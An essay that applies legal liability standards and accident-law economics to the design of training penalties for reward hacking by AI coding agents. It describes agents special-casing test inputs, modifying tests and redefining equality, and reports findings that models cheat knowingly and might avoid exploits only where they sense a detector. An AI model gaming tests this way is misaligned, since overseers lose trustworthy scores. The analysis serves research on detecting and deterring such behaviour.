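# Strict liability versus fault-based standards as models for penalizing AI exploits

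## Exploits, penalties and the standards of liability

Strict liability and fault-based liability are two standards for deciding when an actor is responsible for something it did. Strict liability requires only the act or its result, while a fault standard also requires proof that the actor intended the result, knew about it or took too little care. Designers of AI systems face a similar choice when a system in training or under test commits an exploit, meaning that it earns a high score without achieving what they intended the score to measure. They have to decide whether to penalize every exploit or only those that the system recognized, or should have recognized, as unwanted. This question is separate from the better-known one of which company pays when an AI product injures someone.

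### How scores shape behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. The resulting policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to each action in each situation. A common variant compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt in the group scores the same, the model learns nothing from the task.

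Tests often provide the score for agents that write software. In the setup of *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), the agent is given a code repository and a written description of a problem, and proposes a change to the code. It receives a reward of 1 if a hidden set of tests passes after the change, and 0 otherwise. This is a proxy reward, the score that a computer calculates. The true reward is whether the software now does what the designers wanted, which is often impractical or impossible to compute.

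Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what happens when the two come apart. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is the average total reward that a policy earns by the proxy and J₂ the average total by the true reward. A change that looks like an improvement by the proxy can then be a step backwards in fact. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 by the proxy and 1 in truth, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 by the proxy and 2 in truth, so training pulls the robot towards the worse job. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom happens to be safe. Such luck is rare: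 across all policies that may act at random, Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward teaches nothing. (Safe and useful pairs do exist once the set of possible policies is finite.)

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later proposed a different test, which compares the trained policy with a reference policy such as typical human driving. Under this test, reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the reference policy. The narrower notion of an exploit is the useful one here because both definitions apply to whole policies, while a penalty usually applies to a single attempt.

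*SpecBench* (2026) measures how much higher current coding agents' pass rates are on validation tests than on held-out tests, using 30 large programming tasks that range from parsers to operating system kernels. The gap grows with task complexity, even though the validation scores look uniformly good.

### One agent in three versions

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) is a set of coding tasks that researchers altered so that a model can pass the tests only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more often. *Truthgate* (2026) lists the methods: modifying the tests, redefining what counts as equal, recording extra state, and special-casing. *TestJack* (2026), a framework for auditing coding benchmarks, describes special-casing as writing branches that respond to exactly the inputs the tests use.

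In an invented example of special-casing, a shop asks an agent to write a function that computes its shipping charge, which is 4 euros for parcels of up to 2 kilograms and 7 euros for heavier ones. The task description gives this tariff and says that any exceptions are in a separate file. One of the tests is wrong because it passes only if the function returns 4 euros for a 2.5-kilogram parcel. The agent writes the tariff correctly, then adds a line that returns 4 whenever the weight is exactly 2.5. Every test passes and the reward is 1, but the shop will undercharge for every 2.5-kilogram parcel.

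The same line of code can have three histories.

- In the knowing version, the agent opens the file, finds no exception for 2.5 kilograms, represents the test as a mistake and the extra line as something the shop would not want, and adds the line anyway.
- In the careless version, the agent supposes that 2.5 kilograms must be one of the exceptions. The file would have shown otherwise, and the agent never opens it.
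- In the misled version, the agent opens the file and finds an entry that grants the exception. The entry is a leftover that someone forgot to delete, and nothing within the agent's reach reveals this.

"Knowing" here means that the system represented its behaviour as contrary to the designers' intention when it acted. The term implies nothing about consciousness. How to establish that a system had such a representation is a separate problem.

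### What each standard requires

*R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)*, a 1978 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, provides a useful classification of the legal standards. The Ontario city had hired a contractor to dispose of its garbage. When the contractor's dump polluted a creek, prosecutors charged both the contractor and the city. The court recognized a category of offence between those that require a guilty mind and those that require only the act.

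Absolute liability is the harshest standard. The prosecution need only prove that the defendant did the prohibited thing, and being entirely without fault is no defence. All three versions of the agent would incur the penalty.

Strict liability also spares the prosecution from proving fault, but it allows the defendant a defence, whose scope varies by country. In Australian federal law, the defence is an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, and this is the only difference between strict and absolute liability, according to *6.2 Absolute liability*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the criminal code. The Canadian defence is broader and covers anyone who proves, on the balance of probabilities, that they took all reasonable care. Either version would penalize an agent that acted knowingly or carelessly and excuse one that was misled.

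The two defences give different results for an agent that adds the line without considering exceptions, in a repository that contains no file to consult. Australian law excuses only a person who considered whether the facts existed and got them wrong. Even understandable ignorance is no excuse, and the department's *9.2 Mistake of fact (strict liability)* describes the effect as a duty of inquiry. A Canadian court could excuse the same agent if a reasonable one would have done no more. Cases in which the actor "could not have known" may therefore be treated differently depending on whether the actor formed a false belief or no belief.

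Negligence requires the accuser to show that the actor took less care than a reasonable actor would have taken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case, in which a farmer tried to reduce the risk of his hayrick catching fire, made it worse, and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable although it accepted that he had done his best. A coding agent would likewise be judged by what a competent agent with the same access would have checked, regardless of its own abilities. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, requires more for criminal negligence: the failure to perceive the risk must be a gross deviation from reasonable care. The code also provides that proof of knowledge satisfies a negligence test, so an agent that knowingly cheated would not avoid liability because it did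 so carefully. A negligence standard would therefore penalize an agent that used an exploit knowingly or carelessly, but not one that was misled into using it.

A knowledge requirement is one form of mens rea, the guilty mind needed for most serious crimes, and it covers only knowing exploits. The Canadian judges said that in a true criminal prosecution, a person who fails to make the enquiries a prudent person would make is innocent. But under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. A careless agent that rated the exception as very unlikely and left the file closed might therefore count as knowing.

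### The standards as penalty rules

To express these standards numerically, let R be the proxy reward for an attempt and p the size of the penalty. Let X = 1 if the attempt is an exploit, K = 1 if the system recognized it as one, and C = 1 if the system took less than reasonable care, with each of these three variables 0 otherwise. Following the *Model Penal Code*, C is also 1 whenever K is 1. The table shows the net reward for each version of the agent when R = 1 and p = 1.5.

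| Standard | Reward after penalty | Knowing | Careless | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute liability | R − pX | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Strict liability with a defence | R − pX, but R on proof of the defence | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Negligence | R − pXC | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Knowledge requirement | R − pXK | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Negligence and strict liability with a defence give the same results in the table because the table assumes that everyone knows the facts. The results differ when evidence about care is missing. C then defaults to 1 under strict liability with a defence, so the penalty applies, but to 0 under negligence, so there is no penalty.

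The rules differ most from a court in the entries of 1. An acquittal leaves a defendant roughly where he started, but an agent excused under these rules keeps the full reward for special-casing, and training will make special-casing more probable. This is one reason to distinguish a penalty that withholds the reward the exploit earned from one that subtracts more than that.

Suppose a model attempts the shipping task eight times. Six attempts follow the tariff, fail the faulty test and score 0, and two special-case and score 1. The average is 0.25, so the exploits are 0.75 above it and the correct solutions 0.25 below, and training moves the model towards the exploit. Withholding the reward (p = 1) brings all eight scores to 0, so the model learns nothing, as *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes for tasks whose tests reject every reasonable solution. With p = 1.5,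 the exploits score −0.5, the average falls to −0.125, and the correct solutions are above average. On a task with sound tests, some honest attempts score 1, so withholding the reward is enough to put an exploit below average. How much a penalty must exceed the gain therefore depends on the model's other attempts at the task.

Tort law, the law of private wrongs, similarly separates ordinary damages, which courts tie to the size of the wrong, from punitive damages, which are added on top. The two parts of a training penalty can also follow different standards. A designer could withhold the reward from every exploit and subtract more only where K = 1.

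A separate choice is whether the rule targets an act or a result. The *Model Penal Code* lists conduct and the result of conduct as distinct elements of an offence. For the shipping function, a rule against the act would penalize any line that responds to a specific test input, while a rule against the result would penalize wrong charges on parcels outside the tests. If the shop did have a special price for 2.5 kilograms, the line would be correct, and only the act rule would penalize it. If the agent wrote a perfect function but also rewrote the test file so that the tests could never fail, only a rule against the act of changing the tests would penalize the agent.

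Researchers have used both. The gap in *SpecBench* measures results. *SimHack* (2026) trains models in environments with deliberate loopholes and gives the same full reward for a real solution as for passing the loophole's weaker check. It then sorts attempts into hacks, correct solutions and the rest. It counts one kind of attempt as a hack even though the solution works, on the ground that the attempt shows an intent to hack. Such an attempt achieves what the designers wanted, so it is not an exploit in the sense used here, although designers may have good reason to forbid it. Counting it as a hack on that ground also makes a mental element part of the definition of the act, which is easy to miss because the rule otherwise looks strict.

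### The intention that strict liability leaves in place

The formula R − pX has no term for what the agent intended, but X depends on what the designers intended. Whether the line for 2.5 kilograms is an exploit or a feature depends on what the shop wanted to charge, which no one can determine by inspecting the line.

*ImpossibleBench* avoids the difficulty of identifying exploits because its tasks are designed so that no legitimate solution can pass. Ordinary tasks can be passed legitimately, so exploits are harder to identify. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* counts a passing solution as wrong only if two language models judge it incorrect and running a counterexample confirms the judgement. Some tests also reject correct solutions because they require the exact wording of an error message that the task description never mentions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study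 of training against automatic checkers, shows that if the checker is the only source of feedback on correctness, the correct responses cannot be identified even from a complete record of prompts, responses, scores and gradients. Strict liability therefore removes the need to establish what the agent intended, but it still requires outside information to determine whether a solution does what the task's designer intended.

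The task is easier in law, because a statute describes the prohibited act in advance. Legal systems can also separate knowledge of the facts from knowledge of the law. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a defendant who knew what he was doing is normally guilty even if he did not know it was a crime. Recognition, as K measures it, is harder to divide this way. An agent may represent that it is special-casing a test and also represent this as what the designers want, in which case K = 0. The designers' wishes are more like the owner's consent in a theft case than the text of a statute.

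The legal analogy is weakest for the penalty itself. A fine or a prison term falls on someone who experiences it, and part of the case against absolute liability rests on that. The Canadian judges listed the lost time, the legal costs and the opprobrium of conviction, and spoke of a general revulsion against punishing the morally innocent. A training penalty adjusts parameters, and it can work without the system suffering or understanding it. In an evaluation, where no training follows, the penalty only lowers a reported score. The unfairness of penalizing the misled agent is therefore a weak objection by itself. A stronger objection is that a training penalty lowers the probability of whatever the agent did in that attempt, and the misled agent opened the right file, read it and followed it.

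## How each standard changes the incentive to take care

An actor may still take care even if the penalty ignores how much care it took. Economists have studied the same problem in accident law, asking how the prospect of paying damages affects the precautions people take. By "strict liability" they mean what a criminal lawyer would call absolute liability, under which an injurer pays even for accidents it took every care to avoid. By "due care" they mean the care that the negligence rule requires.

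For a coding agent, taking care means reading the whole task description, opening the file of exceptions, running the function on inputs outside the tests, or asking the user what a strange test is for. All of this takes time and computation, and it also lowers the score if the designers deduct points for long attempts.

### The Hand formula

The best-known formula for due care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a Hudson River pier after men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured it, and sank. Two tugs at the scene had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours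 before it broke loose. The court had to decide whether his absence made the barge's owner partly responsible for the loss.

Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL. Hand put no figures into the formula, and he held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless there was an excuse. He also observed that the probability changes with circumstances, such as an approaching storm, and that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes.

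Due care for a coding agent would vary in the same way. Opening the exceptions file takes one step, so B is tiny, and the agent can already tell from the task description that the file matters. Asking the user to confirm every test in a large project would be a much larger burden and usually prevent nothing.

### Why both rules produce the same care

Suppose an accident would cause harm of 100. An actor that takes no care has a 10% chance of causing one. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the chance to 4%, while care that costs 8 reduces it to 2%. The last two columns show what the actor itself expects to pay under each rule if the court treats moderate care as due care.

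| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost | Actor's cost, strict liability | Actor's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| High | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The moderate level has the lowest total cost because spending 3 on care prevents 6 of expected harm, while spending another 5 prevents only 2 more. Courts have to apply the Hand formula to each extra precaution in this way. A court that compared the whole burden of high care, 8, with the whole expected harm of 10 would wrongly demand the high level.

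Both rules lead the actor to choose moderate care. Under strict liability it bears the total cost, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes that total. Under negligence it pays 3 for due care and nothing for the accidents that still happen. A careful actor sometimes pays damages under strict liability, but care is still worthwhile because it reduces the expected payment from 10 to 4.

### How often to act

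The rules differ in how often they lead the actor to do the risky thing. Suppose each act is worth 5 to the actor and has a total cost of 7. Under strict liability, the actor bears the full 7 and stops. Under negligence, the actor bears only 3, so they continue and gain 2 each time, while society loses 2. If the act were worth 9, the actor would go ahead under either rule, and society would gain.

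This is the activity-level result, which the economist Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, derived in general form. Let x be the actor's level of care, y its activity level, a(x, y) the benefit it gets after paying for care, and l(x) the expected harm per unit of activity. Social welfare is then

W = a(x, y) − y·l(x).

Under strict liability, the actor pays for all the harm, so its own gain equals the social gain, a(x, y) − y·l(x), and the levels of care x and activity y that are best for the actor are also best overall. Under negligence, an actor that takes due care doesn't pay for the expected harm y·l(x), so it maximizes a(x, y) alone and chooses too high a level of activity. Shavell's example is a motorist who drives carefully but goes out on a whim, because he doesn't have to pay for the extra danger to pedestrians.

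In training, the activity level is how often a model tries unusual routes to a high score. For the shipping function, it is how often the agent departs from the written tariff to satisfy a test. A negligence rule would teach the agent to check the exceptions file before departing from the tariff, but not to depart less often, even though some files contain leftover entries and some departures will be exploits despite the check. Strict liability would discourage both skipping the check and departing from the tariff.

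Allowing a defence of reasonable care removes this advantage of strict liability. An actor that proves it took due care pays 3, as it would under negligence, and keeps acting at a social loss. Designers who allow the defence to protect misled systems therefore lose control over how often those systems take the risk.

The result also depends on whose benefits count. Shavell's W includes the injurer's own enjoyment, because a motorist's pleasure in driving is a real benefit. A model's proxy reward is just a number the designers chose, so the benefit that matters is what the designers gain when an unusual route leads to a legitimate solution. Suppose such a route is worth 9 to them on average, but the scoring program credits it with only 5. Strict liability, which imposes a loss of 7, would deter the model from taking the route even though it yields a net gain of 2. Pass-or-fail scoring makes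 this likely, because a brilliant solution earns the same score of 1 as an ordinary one.

Shavell used the activity-level result to explain why courts apply strict liability to ultrahazardous activities and to keeping wild animals. A tiger's owner is doing something unusual and risky, while the neighbours are only leading normal lives, so the owner's activity is the one to reduce. Courts generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, but Shavell (2018) rejects that restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Applied to training, the restriction would exempt special-casing in any model that does it routinely, and those models have the most special-casing to correct.

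### What the rule-maker has to know

To apply the negligence rule in the example, a court must know what each level of care costs and how much risk it removes. Under strict liability, the court only has to establish that the actor caused the accident and how much harm resulted. The actor then has a reason to find the cheapest way of avoiding the payment.

Suppose the actor knows of a precaution, unknown to the court, that costs 1 and reduces the risk to 5%. The total cost would be 6, lower than any in the table. Under strict liability, the actor adopts it. Under negligence, the actor would pay 1 for the precaution and expect to pay 5 in damages, because the court would still find that it had failed to take the standard precaution, so it keeps spending 3 on the standard one. Similarly, if a rule for the shipping task defined care as opening the exceptions file, an agent would get no credit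 for finding a quicker and almost equally reliable check.

Shavell argued that courts leave the activity level out of the definition of due care because they would otherwise have to decide how many miles each person ought to drive, which requires much more information than judging whether someone drove carefully. He added that people and firms tend to make bad choices about any behaviour the standard leaves out, including their activity level and their spending on research into safer technology. The designers of a training run face this problem whenever a system can take precautions that they did not think to list.

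Differences in knowledge can also weigh against strict liability. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) writes that the choice between making people pay for harm and regulating their conduct in advance depends partly on differences in what authorities and private parties know about a risk. Designers often know more than the agent about which exceptions they granted. They may also know that a particular check is effective and takes little effort, in which case requiring it is simpler than waiting for the agent to discover it.

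*The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary on Libertarianism.org, outlines Rizzo's more radical argument, from a 1980 article, that nobody can know enough to set an efficient standard. He argued that because technological change makes efficiency an impossible goal for tort law, courts should stop pursuing it and prefer strict liability. The point about changing technology applies to AI systems, whose available precautions change with every new tool. But under strict liability, the designers must still decide which solutions count as exploits.

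### Where the designers share the blame

In the table, only the actor can affect the risk. Shavell also analysed accidents in which victims can reduce the risk, as pedestrians can by crossing carefully and walking less. He proved that no liability rule based on the two parties' care and the victim's losses leads both to choose the right levels of care and activity. Both would have to bear the whole loss to choose well, but any damages the injurer pays reduce the victim's share.

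When a system exploits a bad test, its designers are in the victim's position, and they can reduce the risk by writing better tests. But Shavell's impossibility result does not apply to them, because a training penalty does not compensate them. The agent can be penalized for the full value of the harm while the designers still bear all of it, so they still have a reason to fix the test.

Shavell noted that a tax on the injurer's activity could correct the negligence rule in these cases. In the worked example, a charge of 4 on every act would raise the cost of acting with due care from 3 to 7, so the injurer would no longer perform an act worth 5. A training scheme could copy this by deducting a small amount for every departure from the tariff and reserving the large penalty for careless exploits. The misled agent would then avoid the large penalty without departing from the tariff too freely.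 However, the deduction would also apply to legitimate departures, and the designers would need to detect departures as well as exploits.

### Actors that cannot pay

Damages deter an actor only up to the amount it can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such an actor takes too little care and engages in risky activity too often.

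The problem is milder under negligence. Suppose the actor in the table owns 40. Under strict liability, taking no care costs it 4 (10% of 40) and moderate care costs 4.6 (3 for the care plus 4% of 40), so it takes none. Under negligence, taking no care also costs 4, but due care costs only 3 because an actor that takes due care isn't liable. With these numbers, strict liability produces moderate care only if the actor owns more than 50, while negligence does so if it owns more than 30. Strict liability also loses its advantage in controlling activity levels. An actor that owns 40 and values the act at 5 goes ahead without any care, at a social loss of 5 each time.

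A minimum score limits the penalty for an exploit, just as an injurer's assets limit the damages they can pay. If scores run from 0 to 1, a detected exploit can score no lower than 0, the same as an honest failure. Let s be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and d the chance that a detector catches an exploit. An honest attempt earns s on average and an exploit earns 1 − d, so the exploit is less profitable only if d > 1 − s. When honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, a detector that catches a little over 20% of exploits is enough. When they never succeed, as with the faulty shipping test, even a 99% detection rate doesn't make the exploit unprofitable, because the agent would score 0 without it.

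If the designers allow scores below 0, the penalty p must satisfy dp > 1 − s. With a 50% detection rate (d = 0.5) and a task that honest attempts never pass (s = 0), p must exceed 2, so each exploit caught scores below −1. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes injurers who cannot pay from those whom victims never sue. The distinction matters here because designers can compensate for missed exploits with a larger penalty, but only until the score reaches its minimum.

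Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also dispute that negligence always copes better with these problems. Much depends on whether care takes effort or money. In Shavell's model, it takes effort but does not use up the actor's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds that the ranking of the two rules reverses when care costs money. Deductions for long attempts are like a money cost. When a penalty reduces the score to 0, the deduction makes no difference, so care lowers the agent's final score only when the agent is not caught. This reduces the expected loss from taking care under strict liability and weakens the argument that limited scores favor negligence.

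### Uncertain standards and wrong prices

So far the court has judged care perfectly. In 1986 the law-and-economics scholars Richard Craswell and John Calfee found that actors who cannot be sure how a court will judge them may take too little care or too much. Both effects appear in the worked example. If the court recognizes only one careless injurer in five, the expected cost of taking no care falls from 10 to 2. Due care costs 3, so the actor takes no care.

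Court errors can also lead to too much care. Suppose a fourth level of care costs 4 and leaves a risk of 3.5%, for a total cost of 7.5, which makes it slightly wasteful. If the court mistakenly finds half of the actors at the moderate level negligent but only a tenth of those at the new level, the moderate level costs the actor 5 and the new one 4.35. The actor then chooses the new level, even though the extra care is not worth its cost. A judge who reads an agent's transcript could create the same incentive by treating a long list of checks as evidence of diligence. Training would then encourage long lists of checks, whether or not they prevented exploits.

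Strict liability avoids errors in judging care but is more sensitive to errors in the size of the penalty. In the original example, it produces moderate care for any penalty between 50 and 250. Below that range the actor takes no care, and above it the actor takes a wastefully high level of care. A negligence rule with an accurate standard produces moderate care for any penalty above 30, however large, because an actor who complies faces no penalty. Strict liability reliably produces the right activity level only at the correct penalty of 100, and negligence does not reliably produce it at any penalty for carelessness.

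*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) draws a similar distinction between two kinds of legal cost. A price is what someone pays for doing a permitted thing, and a sanction is what they suffer for doing a forbidden one. According to Living Economics' summary of the article, a sanction makes costs jump when behaviour becomes illegal, which helps keep people within the law even if the penalty is not quite right. Pricing is most useful when the costs of complying differ greatly between actors, because those with a good reason to act can pay and continue.

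Sanctions and prices suit different parts of the training problem. A sanction fits exploits because an exploit, by definition, does not achieve what the designers wanted, so there is no reason to allow it even when the system would gain more than it loses from the penalty. Some unusual routes lead to better solutions, so a price suits them better. A price equal to the harm a route can be expected to cause would discourage only routes whose expected benefit is less than that harm.

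### Does a trained system respond to a price?

Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, argue that robots will treat legal penalties entirely as costs. They open with a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, someone switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned to fly out of the circle when it was far from the centre, because this was the quickest way back. They point out that the drone had followed its instructions exactly.

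Lemley and Casey argue that a programmer can express a prohibition in only two ways. One is a fixed rule, such as "if the light is red, do not enter the junction", which works like a court order. The other is a negative weight in the calculation that chooses the robot's actions, which works like a price. Fixed rules need a complete list of exceptions, such as entering the junction to avoid an oncoming truck, so most robots will have to use weights. A robot that uses weights will run the red light whenever the benefit exceeds the weight. Such a robot, which Lemley and Casey call *rabota economicus*, resembles the "bad man" of the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who looks at the law only to find out the penalty for breaking it.

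They caution that a robot responds to a penalty only if someone has put it into the robot's objective, so a fine has no effect on a system that maximizes something other than money. They also warn that penalizing bad outcomes might shut down a new and better approach whose benefits outweigh its occasional failures.

The claim fits a system that predicts the results of several plans, subtracts the expected penalties and selects the best. It fits less well when the penalty works only through gradient updates, the small adjustments to a model's parameters that follow each group of scored attempts. Averaged over enough attempts, these updates push the model towards a higher expected score, so a penalty of 3 with a 50% chance of detection counts as a deduction of 1.5. But the updates depend on the scores that attempts have received, and they work even if the model has no information about the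 penalty. A penalty that no attempt has yet incurred therefore has no effect on the model.

A well-informed rational actor would never try an exploit with a gain of 1 and an expected penalty of 1.5. A model that learns by updates may try it by chance, and half the time the detector will miss it and training will make it more probable. The difference grows when penalties are large and rare. The economist Gary Becker argued that authorities can compensate for a low chance of detection by raising the punishment, and Lemley and Casey suggest that this idea may suit robots especially well, because people will not see them as victims of unfair bad luck. With a 1% chance of detection and a penalty of 150, the expected penalty is again 1.5. But the detector has a 61% chance of missing all of the first 50 exploits, in which case training will have rewarded the behaviour 50 times. If the designers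 also limit the size of scores or updates to keep training stable, the eventual penalty of 150 will have much less than its full effect.

In the worked example, the actor chooses moderate care because it knows that doing so lowers the risk of an exploit from 10% to 4%. A model has to learn this from its scores. Consider a group of eight attempts, four careful and four careless, in which every attempt succeeds honestly unless it produces an exploit. There is a 56% chance that the group contains no exploit. In that case all eight attempts score the same, and the model learns nothing about care. If the designers deduct points for length, the careless attempts score higher because they are shorter, and the model learns to be careless. Over many groups the penalty for exploits can outweigh this effect, but a rule that scored care directly would give a clear signal in every group.

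Training also finds precautions less reliably than actors do in the legal model. If none of the sampled attempts opens the exceptions file, a strict penalty can make the special-case line less probable, but it can't make opening the file more probable except by accident. Leaving precautions to the actor is therefore an advantage only if the model already tries useful ones often enough for training to select them. Designers can help by rewarding the check directly at first, even if they later penalize every exploit.

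A trained model also keeps its changed parameters after the penalty is removed, whereas a driver who cared only about parking fines will park where he likes once the city abolishes them. Cooter's *Expressive Law and Economics* describes a similar lasting change in people who internalize a social norm and then suffer psychologically for breaking it, even when nobody else punishes them. But Cooter's rational person accepts the norm because it brings an advantage, and a model has no such choice. The update may also teach the model something narrower than the norm, such as avoiding exploits only where it recognizes signs of a detector, in which case it would behave much like Holmes's bad man.

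For accidents involving self-driving cars, Lemley and Casey conclude that the law should keep the Hand formula's cost comparison and ignore consciousness of fault. That is reasonable for a machine whose objective contains accurate costs, since its state of mind adds nothing to the calculation. When the penalty is a gradient update, designers have a practical reason to care what the system represented. The same penalty that discourages the knowing agent from overriding a correct tariff may discourage the misled agent from consulting the exceptions file.

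## Proving what the actor knew

Legislators often drop the fault requirement because knowledge is hard to prove. A defendant can easily deny it, and the prosecutor then needs witnesses, documents and time to disprove the denial. In nineteenth-century Britain, prosecutors could rarely show that a factory owner had known about unsafe conditions, so few owners faced trial. Parliament then created offences that did not require proof of knowledge, and convictions increased. In 1933 the American law professor Francis Sayre called these "public-welfare offences", a name still used. Typical examples are selling adulterated food and selling alcohol to minors. Courts handle large numbers of these cases and usually impose only a fine.

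Under strict liability, courts convict some blameless people. In *Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain v Storkwain* (1986), a pharmacist supplied drugs to someone who presented a forged prescription. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that the pharmacist was blameless but upheld the conviction. The usual justification is that drug misuse is so grave a problem that pharmacists should take even unreasonable care over prescriptions. The misled coding agent is in much the same position as the pharmacist, since it relied on a leftover entry in the exceptions file that looked genuine.

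The argument from proof also applies to training. Suppose that honest attempts at a task succeed 60% of the time, that a detector catches half of all exploits, and that the penalty withholds the reward of 1. If the penalty applies to every exploit caught, an exploit earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 that an honest attempt earns. Now suppose the penalty also requires proof that the system recognized the exploit, and that this proof is available for only half of the exploits caught. A knowing exploit then earns 0.75 on average, more than an honest attempt. The proof requirement makes the penalty too weak to deter even knowing exploits, although the detector catches as many as before.

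### When to ask about the state of mind

Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist and magistrate, wanted to remove the fault requirement from criminal convictions. In *Crime and the Criminal Law* (1963), she argued that if the purpose of the law is to prevent harmful acts, courts should not ignore the ones that people commit by accident or through carelessness. She thought the defendant's state of mind mattered only after conviction, when the court had to decide how to prevent another offence, since a deliberate offender and a forgetful one may need different treatment. She also doubted that an observer could reliably tell whether an offender had been unable to resist an impulse or had simply not resisted it.

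Wootton's scheme is easy to apply to training. The designers would first ask only whether the extra line in the shipping function was an exploit, which it was in all three versions. They would then choose a remedy. They might subtract more than the reward the knowing agent gained, add tasks that reward the careless agent for opening the exceptions file, or, for the misled agent, delete the leftover entry and discard the attempt. If they misjudged what the agent knew, they would choose a poor remedy, but they would still respond to the exploit.

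The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended the fault requirement against Wootton in essays collected in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He agreed that criminal law exists to prevent harm, but he thought the state needed a separate justification for its choice of whom to punish. In his view, it should punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey. Hart also valued the fault requirement because it lets people foresee when the law will interfere with their lives and largely avoid that interference through their own choices. Under Wootton's scheme, even a blow that a policeman could see was an accident would be a matter for official investigation and might lead to compulsory treatment. Hart added that some offences, such as attempts, are impossible to identify without considering what the person intended.

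The most familiar defence of the fault requirement is probably desert, the idea that punishment is appropriate only for wrongdoing. Hart gave desert a smaller role. He did not think punishment was meant to make wicked people suffer, but he held that punishing the innocent is unfair even when the aim is deterrence.

English judges took Hart's side soon afterwards. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), the defendant let a farmhouse to students and visited only occasionally. When the tenants smoked cannabis there, a court convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose, although she knew nothing about it. The House of Lords quashed the conviction. Lord Reid said that when a statute does not mention mens rea, judges must presume that Parliament did not mean to make criminals of people who were in no way blameworthy. Judges more readily set this presumption aside for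 regulatory offences, where convictions carry little stigma and penalties are small. A training penalty carries no stigma, so on these criteria it is closer to a regulatory offence than to a drugs conviction.

### Hart's reasons in a training run

The objection that blameless actors don't deserve punishment has little force when the penalty is a training update. Designers routinely apply updates to blameless behaviour, such as honest attempts that fail, and nobody regards this as unjust. The objection would matter if updates could cause the system morally significant harm, but it would then apply to honest failures as well as to exploits.

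Fair opportunity still matters as the practical question of whether there was a better action for training to encourage. The careless agent could have opened the file, but the misled agent had already done so. Penalizing the misled agent can only make it rely less on all entries, including genuine ones.

How much damage this does depends on how common leftover entries are. Let q be the share of entries that are leftovers, and let the penalty be 1.5 as before. An agent that follows an entry earns 1 if it is genuine and −0.5 if it is a leftover, which averages 1 − 1.5q. An agent that ignores the entry fails the test and earns 0. Training therefore favours following the file as long as fewer than two-thirds of the entries are leftovers. Rare penalties for blameless mistakes are mostly harmless here because the rewards from genuine entries outweigh them. They would matter more if the penalty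 were larger, or if ignoring the file sometimes earned a reward.

Predictability favors strict liability in training, although Hart used it to argue for a fault requirement. Citizens need to foresee penalties so that they can plan their lives. A model in training makes no such plans, but its scores must be consistent enough to learn from. A knowledge requirement can make them less consistent, because two identical exploits receive different scores if only one transcript contains evidence of recognition. Strict liability gives both the same score, provided that the designers can identify exploits reliably.

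Hart's point about attempts applies here almost unchanged. Suppose the agent tries to rewrite the shipping test but lacks permission to edit the file. It earns no reward, so it has not committed an exploit, and a rule that penalizes only exploits does not cover the attempt, though the designers would still want to know about it. They could forbid any command that tries to edit a test, but many attempts are harder to describe in advance, and the designers can identify those only from evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

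### Asking the model

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, monitored models' stated reasoning to detect and catalogue exploits in its own evaluations. It concluded that the systems cheated even though they were aware that this was not what users intended. If that is right, many exploits by recent models resemble the version of the shipping agent example in which the agent acts knowingly.

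Researchers can look for such awareness more directly by questioning the model after the exploit, as METR did in 2025 with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Suppose the shipping agent has finished its work and a researcher asks whether the shop wanted the extra line. If the agent says no, it evidently has the information and the ability to classify the line as unwanted. That rules out one innocent explanation, that the model cannot tell the difference.

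The model may have first made this judgement when it was asked the question, not when it wrote the line. Such an admission is therefore better evidence of negligence than of knowledge, because it shows what the model could have recognized if it had considered the matter.

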